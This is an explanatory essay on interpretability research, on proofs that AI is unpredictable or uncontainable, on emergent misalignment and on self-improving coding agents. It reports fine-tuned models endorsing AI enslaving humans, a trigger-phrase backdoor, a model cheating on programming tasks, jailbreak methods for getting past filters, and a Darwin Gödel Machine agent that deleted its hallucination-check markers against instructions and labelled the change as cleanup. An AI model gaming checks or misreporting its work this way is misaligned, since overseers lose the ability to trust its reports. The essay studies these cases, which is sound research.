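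### Networks that are mostly zeros

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to explain, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on the task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of ordinary networks that predict text equally well.

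One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

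Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model lose track of the nesting. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the cases it came from.

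Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and took about a day to interpret each one. The components of the quotation circuit have 32 other connections that the circuit doesn't use, so these components presumably do other jobs too. Nobody has yet kept such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the researchers think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Setting more of the weights to zero also made the models perform worse, much as the rewritten T7 virus grew more slowly than the natural one. However, larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret.

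*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translation between their internal states, so that the sparse network can help explain the ordinary one.

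### Concepts a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the concepts a model is ready to put into words. At each point in a text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which small change to that list would most raise the chance of the model producing the word, either then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They used that change as the word's pattern, and could then describe an internal state by the words whose patterns it contained.

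When researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated step like this, replacing the pattern produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

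These patterns never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal states, and some of the model's processing doesn't depend on them. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such processing to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing.

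In a test on 90 questions with a hidden step, the patterns could describe only a small share of the variation in the model's internal state, but that share redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. The method therefore seems to find something important. But knowing that a model represents "spider" on the way to "8" does not explain how its weights get from one to the other. Similarly, someone can learn a lot about a running program by watching its variables and still be unable to write the program.

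### Does understanding shorten a proof?

"Satisfying insight" is a matter of opinion. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests a stricter standard by using explanations to prove that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. A good explanation should make the proof short, meaning that a computer can check it quickly, and the guaranteed accuracy close to the real accuracy.

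Running a network on every input proves how well it performs without requiring any understanding of how it works, but the proof can be very long. The networks in the experiment had to pick the largest of several numbers. With four places and 64 possible numbers for each, there are 16,777,216 inputs. If the explanation is that attention settles on the largest number and the network then copies it to the output, a proof can use the maximum interference from smaller numbers for each possible largest number, instead of checking every combination.

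The experiment gave preliminary support to this idea. More understanding led to shorter proofs, and explanations closer to what the networks did led to better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method favours precise explanations, since vague ones give weak guarantees.

But these were one-layer networks, and even there the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. Suppose a hundred of them each shift a score by 0.1. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 1. A proof that covers the worst case has to allow for a shift of 10, and the problem gets worse as errors pass from one step to the next.

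An explanation fails the test if a proof that uses it is no shorter and gives no better guarantee than one that ignores it. The general claim that understanding shortens proofs would be in doubt if people could reliably predict and repair a network for which no short proof gave a useful guarantee. But it would be hard to show that no such proof exists.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The researchers who developed compact proofs suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict networks' behaviour from their internals, works on such estimates. It relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians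 would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. The circuit has 3n wires, and the striking property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros, and a random shuffle would send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also do. The chance that it would send none is less than 1 in 10^444. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

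The conjecture is that one fast checking program can recognise such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short text called the "advice". It must accept some advice for every circuit that has the property, but none for 99 per cent of random circuits. The advice is not quite a proof, since the checker may be wrong about a few circuits. If no errors were allowed, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

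The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about this because a trained network is also a striking coincidence, in that its loss is far lower than a random network's. But in *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use it. So even if the conjecture is true and something similar holds for neural networks, people may still be unable to turn a network back into a design.

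A single baffling circuit could not refute the conjecture, because someone could write a checker that is hard-coded to accept that circuit. A refutation has to show that every possible checker misses some circuit. Eric Neyman of ARC points out that a proof might do this without identifying the circuits. He also reports that small circuits from one series of experiments had the property for immediately visible reasons, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about large circuits. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. ARC also says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture proved false.

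For wide networks with random weights, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of average output that beat those from running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because their structure has to be explained. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure.

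### Was Wolfram right?

Wolfram predicted, based on his simple rule arrays, that people will find no general explanation of how trained systems work. If he meant that training always produces something that merely happens to work, the modular addition network is a counterexample. Its method is a pair of trigonometric identities, which a person can now write down as a design. He could reply that modular addition has a neat solution, while recognising a cat or continuing a story may not.

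He seems to have been too pessimistic about how much people could learn from the "pockets" of predictable behaviour in a trained system. People can now read and change the hidden "spider", which is the kind of thing they want to know about. On the larger point, nothing published by mid-2026 contradicts him. Every explanation of a production model covers only particular prompts or one type of internal state, and leaves most of the computation unexplained. A method that produced short proofs with good guarantees for most trained networks would disprove his claim, though failure to find one could never prove it.

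### How much to expect from partial success

The part of a trained network that researchers can explain will probably grow. In 2023 the standard example of an explained network had one layer and added numbers. In 2026 researchers were altering single steps of reasoning in commercial language models. They can also record every number in a network as it runs, and change how they train it to make it easier to explain.

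However, researchers have mostly explained what looked easiest, so their successes are weak evidence that the rest can be explained. The work is also slow. At nine connections a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to explain a sparse network with ten million nonzero weights. Software will certainly speed this up, and circuits that share parts will need less work, but the most capable models are not sparse.

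Cryptography gives another reason for caution. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading it than from running it. Neural networks are not normally trained to hide anything, but this shows that even when a program has a clear design behind it, people may not be able to recover that design. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching structure form during training, as Nanda and colleagues did on a small scale when they tracked the five frequencies.

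Partial success is therefore good evidence that people will explain more, but not that they will explain everything. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of a quarter of prompts comes closest to a measure of progress. If researchers drew prompts at random each year and judged the explanations by a fixed standard, a rising share of explained prompts would be better evidence of progress than more circuits that they chose because they looked simple.

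## What can be predicted about a program nobody specified?

People can rely on a program they cannot explain, as long as they can predict it well enough. Users of a large language model, for example, may want to know exactly how it will answer a particular question, how many of a thousand questions it will get right, or whether it will ever tell anyone how to make a nerve agent. These three predictions require different kinds of evidence. The mathematical arguments that AI is unpredictable are mostly about the third kind, predicting that a program will never do something.

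### Exact outputs

The obvious way to find out what a program will do is to run a copy of it on the same input. If the process is computationally irreducible, no other method is substantially faster. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so each run shows only one of the answers they might give.

Running a copy of a program isn't enough to predict its behavior if the program acts in a world that nobody can copy. Many physical systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, one that starts at a millionth of the acceptable size becomes too large after 20 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more steps. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no algorithmic agent can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will hold. The paper is an unreviewed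 preprint, and its proof is only a sketch that links the question to the halting problem without showing how to turn one into the other. Even if the claim is right, forecasters don't need a method that works for every environment to learn how quickly their own forecasts go wrong.

Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can predict everything a more intelligent agent will do, because anyone who could would have to be just as intelligent. This argument is more convincing for single decisions than for results. Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted all its moves without playing chess as well as it did, but anyone could predict that it would beat a beginner.

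### From the halting problem to uncontrollable AI

The best-known argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world.
2. To contain the machine, people must stop R whenever running it on D would cause harm, and let it run otherwise.
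3. This requires a method that determines, for any R and D, whether harm will result.
4. Such a method would solve the halting problem, because someone could write a program that runs any program T in isolation and does harm only if T stops. So the method cannot exist.
5. A superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and the world may give it any input. Nobody can therefore be sure of containing it.

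Step 4 is correct, and it is Rice's theorem applied to harm. The weak points are steps 2 and 5.

Step 2 requires the guard to let every harmless program run. No theorem rules out a guard that stops every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard would never let a harmful program run, but it would stop some harmless ones, perhaps including the most useful. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible and conclude that people will at best have to accept a small error rate. But those errors could all be false alarms, in which the guard stops a harmless program.

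Step 5 of the proof needs a machine that actually runs T for as long as it takes and then causes harm if T stops. A machine that can simulate any program won't necessarily do this. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine, but hardly anyone given an arbitrary program would work through it for years and then hurt somebody because it had stopped.

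The theorem does not support the claim that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". IMDEA Networks, where one of the researchers works, claimed in its announcement *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that they had shown this. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, but bases it on arguments and evidence from several fields rather than a single proof.

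### One method for all programs, or a proof for one

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the main objection, which applies to any use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that people could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

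That addition matters because a single program can be as hard to predict as programs in general. An interpreter is one program that runs whatever code its user types in, and no method can determine for every input whether it will halt. An AI system that can write and run code without limits contains an interpreter.

CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This seems too optimistic. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, and nobody can yet say whether it halts, although a proof may exist.

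Alfonseca and colleagues used the Busy Beaver game to show how hard containment would be. At the time, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would never halt but could not prove it. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled every case, which the undecidability of the halting problem did not prevent.

There are also proofs about much larger programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C that they had written with the proof in mind, meets its specification. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of programs that nobody had written, 45 small neural networks trained to advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. They proved that one of these networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from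 the left. The proof covers every input within stated ranges, so people know that the network will never give different advice within those ranges.

### Programs that always stop

The peer-reviewed paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, someone could check the output for all 2^L possible inputs. This takes about a million trials for 20 bits and about 10^236 for a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels.

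An AI agent can lose the guarantee that it will stop. It typically calls a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished, and that signal might never come. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

They claim that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a program could take a number n, run some machine T for n steps, and print "harm" if T has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but finding out whether it ever prints "harm" means solving the halting problem for T. Their neural network avoids this difficulty because its inputs have a fixed size. As they point out, a decidable question can still have an unfavourable answer, so a system that always halts can still be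 harmful.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid checking every input. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a safe default. The combined system provably never releases an output that the judge rejects, just as a chess program with a legality checker never breaks the rules. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

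### Finite machines and the cost of checking

Every real computer has finite memory, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. But with only 1,000 bits, 2^M is about 10^301. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that about 2^80 steps are enough to determine whether a program halts. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would take two weeks to run that many.

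In *The Alignment Trap*, an unreviewed preprint, Yao (2025) argues that checking a system's safety is "coNP-complete". Roughly, this means that one harmful input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but there is probably no fast general method for proving that a safe system is safe. The claim is plausible, since Katz and colleagues proved a closely related result about the kind of network they studied. But the claim concerns the hardest cases, and Katz and colleagues could still verify properties of their own networks.

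Yao also claims that safe machine learning is logically contradictory. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, but teaching a system to be safe takes comprehensive examples, and Yao argues that nobody can produce those without already knowing the rules. But people can correctly label thousands of triangles without a complete definition of a triangle. Their examples may leave out important cases, which is a serious practical problem but not a contradiction.

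*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, replies directly to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though doing so may be infeasible, but argues that a guarantee for a general AI system must cover every finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. This theorem does not rule out certifying one computer, which requires an answer only for that computer. Gumbau Mezquita wants an answer for every configuration because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them, so the argument depends on self-modification.

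Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no checker for all systems can be fast, always reach a verdict and always be right. Programmers have long accepted this limit. Many compilers check quickly that a program never mixes up text and numbers by rejecting any program they can't verify, including some that would have run without a problem.

### A proof about the wrong property

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a theorem that is meant to show that any set of filters on a language model will let some harmful prompts through. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency.

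The proof doesn't establish this. It adapts Chaitin's result about shortest programs, and shows that for a large enough n, no checker can confirm that every program that prints a certain banned prompt is longer than n. But a filter can block a prompt without determining how long those programs are. Suppose a policy bans every prompt that contains the word "bomb". It bans infinitely many prompts, which is all the main proof requires of a policy, and a one-line filter catches them all. The proof also describes a program that goes through the banned prompts in order, so it assumes that a program can recognise them.

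Vassilev may still be right that attackers will keep getting past filters. The manuscript lists methods such as putting a request into a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters. These work because nobody can say exactly what makes a request harmful. This is the problem von Neumann raised about triangles, and it has little to do with Gödel's work.

In the peer-reviewed article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also say they have proved that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general AI agents. They base the proof on the halting problem, so the same objection applies unless they can show that a particular agent has to run arbitrary programs. In their experiment, chatbots held ten ethical debates, with 1,029 comments in total. Openly available models changed their stated opinions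 under pressure more often than commercial ones did, but this isn't evidence for or against the theorem.

### What clean tests show

When nobody can prove that a program is safe, people test it. Suppose it fails on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

If a program's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about 5 per cent. At any higher rate the chance is smaller, so someone who runs n trials and sees no failures can give 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

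Three hundred trials without a failure therefore give a limit of 1 per cent, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million such trials. Even that limit may be too weak, because a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day could stay within it and still fail a thousand times a day. The usual target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems is less than one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years on one machine.

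The 3/n rule also holds only if the trials resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. An attacker searches for inputs that cause a failure instead of choosing them at random. Users may start asking about things the testers never thought of. And if anyone retrains the program, the old trials no longer count, because they tested a different program.

Understanding how a system works can sometimes replace trials, as it did when Thompson and Layzell judged that the evolved tone discriminator was unlikely to fail after a month.

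### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described a change that spread far beyond the inputs its makers had in mind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also began to give disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, roughly meaning malicious or hostile to people. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance,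 the rate was only about 6 per cent.

They called this "emergent misalignment" and ran several controls:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.
- Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.
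- Another model saw insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. With the trigger, about half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Without it, fewer than one in a thousand were.

The control with the security class shows that the change depends not only on the flawed code but also on what the request implies about the assistant's intentions. A clean test doesn't rule out the change, because a tester who didn't know the trigger phrase could ask hundreds of questions and see nothing wrong.

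Before publication, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

Explanations followed within months. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature inside GPT-4o that was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and other harmful advice. They found that making a model harmful in general takes a smaller change to its weights than making it harmful in only one area. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other subjects.

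These explanations fit together. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and the easiest way for it to start writing secretly flawed code may be to imitate someone who would. A test that researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 supported this account. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in other situations. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. It's encouraging that people could predict this, but they did so only after someone had come across the original effect.

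### Averages have the best record

Predictions of average performance have often been good, even for systems that nobody can explain in detail. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as people spend more computation on training. In their data,

loss is proportional to C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI later used a similar curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

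In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that such scaling laws have been highly predictive of how capabilities improve with computation, at least over a limited range. They also note that simple versions sometimes break down. For example, on a reasoning task that involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

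Knowing an average also helps little in predicting individual cases. Crutchfield and colleagues predicted how often their density rules would be right, but couldn't tell from those predictions which starting rows the rules would get wrong. Betley and colleagues could have measured the average quality of the code their model wrote precisely without learning that the model would recommend enslaving humanity.

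Predictions that a program will never do something have been reliable only where people have proved them, as they have for Klein's operating system and some of the collision-avoidance networks. Nobody has proved that a large language model will never explain how to make a nerve agent. Tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on how often it does so for the kinds of questions tested.

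## What changes when a system rewrites itself?

Any change to a program resets the count of clean trials behind the 3/n rule and can invalidate a proof. A system that rewrites its own code may make hundreds of changes with nobody watching, so people can end up running code that nobody has checked.

In principle, a system that rewrites its own code can solve only problems that some fixed program could also solve with the same outside resources, such as the language model the system calls. The system is an ordinary program whose data include instructions, so one fixed program could simulate the whole process, including the edits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this argument for several designs.

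When a system rewrites itself, each version designs the next. If one version evaluates changes badly, the fault can spread to every later version, including the code that might have detected it. Gumbau Mezquita concluded that a guarantee for such a system must cover every configuration it could turn into. This is easier if the system follows a strict rule about which changes to accept, because the rule limits the configurations it can reach.

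### A machine that needs proof

The strictest rule is to accept only changes with a proven benefit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design that works like this:

1. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot. The other part searches for proofs.
2. The program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the costs of computing, what is known about the environment, and the initial program itself.
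3. The axioms also define a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life.
4. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and shares time among them much as Levin's search does. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which makes it impossible to insert a false theorem.
5. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite, called "switchprog". The searcher looks for a proof that

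   expected utility of running switchprog now > expected utility of leaving the program as it is

6. As soon as it finds one, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for better rewrites. If a rewrite would make the machine slightly faster but get in the way of a much better rewrite that the machine could expect to find within the hour, the inequality is false. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

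A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Because of Gödel's theorem, even unlimited computing power would not remove this limit. With limited resources, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber noted that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves that any rewrite is worthwhile, so it runs its initial program forever.

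He did not think this should worry anyone, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. But people adopt changes on evidence alone all the time. For example, an engineer might add a tool to a program and keep it because the program then solves more tasks. A Gödel machine could in principle use evidence too, since its axioms can include probabilities, but it would need a formal model of, say, how a language model responds to a new tool, and nobody has one.

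*A flaw in the Gödel Machine*, a short forum post, suggests that when the machine can't decide whether a change is an improvement, it should copy itself and make the change in only one copy. The post offers this as a possible justification for evolution. If every copy did this 30 times, there would be over a billion copies, so the machine would need a way to discard the worse ones, which amounts to selection. However, a Gödel machine may copy itself only if it first proves that doing so would be beneficial.

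### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Another difficulty arises when one proof-based system wants to hand control to another. Suppose machine A is considering a faster successor, B. Both use the proof system T, and B acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. Before switching B on, A wants to prove that everything B does will be safe. For this it needs, for every action a that B might take, a proof in T of

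if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. A would therefore have to prove in advance that each of B's possible actions is safe, which would leave little for B to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

Löb's proof resembles Gödel's. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

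1. Within T, assume that T proves S. T can check proofs, so T also proves "T proves S". Combining this with S gives a proof of φ in T.
2. Since T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", it follows that φ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show, within T, that if T proves S, then φ. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves S". Together with step 3, this proves φ.

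If φ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

B could avoid the obstacle by using a weaker proof system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are sound. But every successor would then have to reason in a weaker system than its designer did, even though each rewrite is meant to be an improvement.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what is "assertible" to the proof system. This lets an agent accept another agent's particular judgements, but approving in advance every judgement that a successor might make is harder. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the original agent can consider each conclusion as it arrives. For a self-modifying machine, that could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

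Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief once their sentences can refer to themselves. Löb's argument needs three rules:

- An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q.
- An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- An agent knows everything that the logic can prove.

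The paper presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and, it argues, still describe human-like knowledge and belief reasonably well.

An agent could also settle for less than certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but the paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers it plausible that a method for making mathematical estimates could trust itself, because it can revise an estimate when a better argument turns up.

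Relying on probability rather than proof lets errors accumulate again. If each version is 99 per cent likely to choose a good successor, and the risks are independent, the chance that 100 rewrites in a row go well is about 37 per cent. This is still probably the most useful way round the obstacle for software that contains a neural network, since proofs about such software are scarce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

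Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. It keeps an archive of agents and works as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
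3. It analyses the parent's test logs to propose one new feature, and the parent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. The best agents on one of the two benchmarks attempt 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system rewrites only the code around the language model. The model's weights never change, and neither do the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

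Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7 per cent, compared with 14.2 for the starting agent. A drop like this is expected when a search uses a small test to pick the best of many candidates, because the winner's score is usually partly due to luck.

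The archive kept two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that a search keeping only improvements would have discarded, because they scored lower than their parents. Runs without an archive did worse, as did runs in which the original agent made all the changes.

SWE-bench has since turned out to be a poor measure. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. These findings cast more doubt on the scores than on the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same language model, with the same training. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score.

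The changes are easy to understand. One of the most fruitful was a command that replaces a piece of text in a file if the text occurs exactly once. Before this, the agent had to overwrite the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best. A programmer could have thought of any of these changes, so these agents are not good examples of software that no one could design.

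### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem, which was that the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

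After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This left the check with nothing to find, but the problem was still unsolved. The comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which makes it look like routine cleanup.

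The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

### Systems that followed

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will perform. This is a problem for designs such as the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), lets the agent with the best score make the next change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its descendants' results. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants solve 20%, while another solves 40% and its descendants solve 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second agent as a parent. Under certain assumptions, a system that had access to the true potential of every agent's descendants could behave like a Gödel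 machine. In practice, that potential has to be estimated from the descendants that already exist.

The Mendel Gödel Machine makes better use of failures. Earlier systems usually based each change on one failed attempt at one task, as Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). If the task depends on ten parts of the agent's code, any of the ten could be at fault. If the agent also fails another task that shares only two of those parts, those two become the most likely causes. The system can also compare two unrelated agents on the same task. These comparisons use information that selection in Valiant's model discards. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without changing the model.

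Some systems change more of themselves, or change themselves more often. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people and designed for coding, to turn test logs into instructions. In the new system, the agent can also rewrite that procedure.

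This version improved about as much on Polyglot as the original had. It also learned to design rewards for training a simulated robot and to predict which research papers a conference would accept. On the prediction task, it scored 0.71 on new papers. The starting agent had scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one.

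Improvement procedures that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots also produced much better programs for grading mathematics, while the original procedure typically achieved nothing in 50 attempts. So the system had become better at making improvements, at least on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the way parents were chosen also stayed fixed.

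### What proof keeps and what selection keeps

A Gödel machine would have had to prove that a particular language model would do better with the text-replacement command before adopting it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine only had to try it. Selection can therefore reach many useful changes that proof can't, at least with the proofs people and machines can find today.

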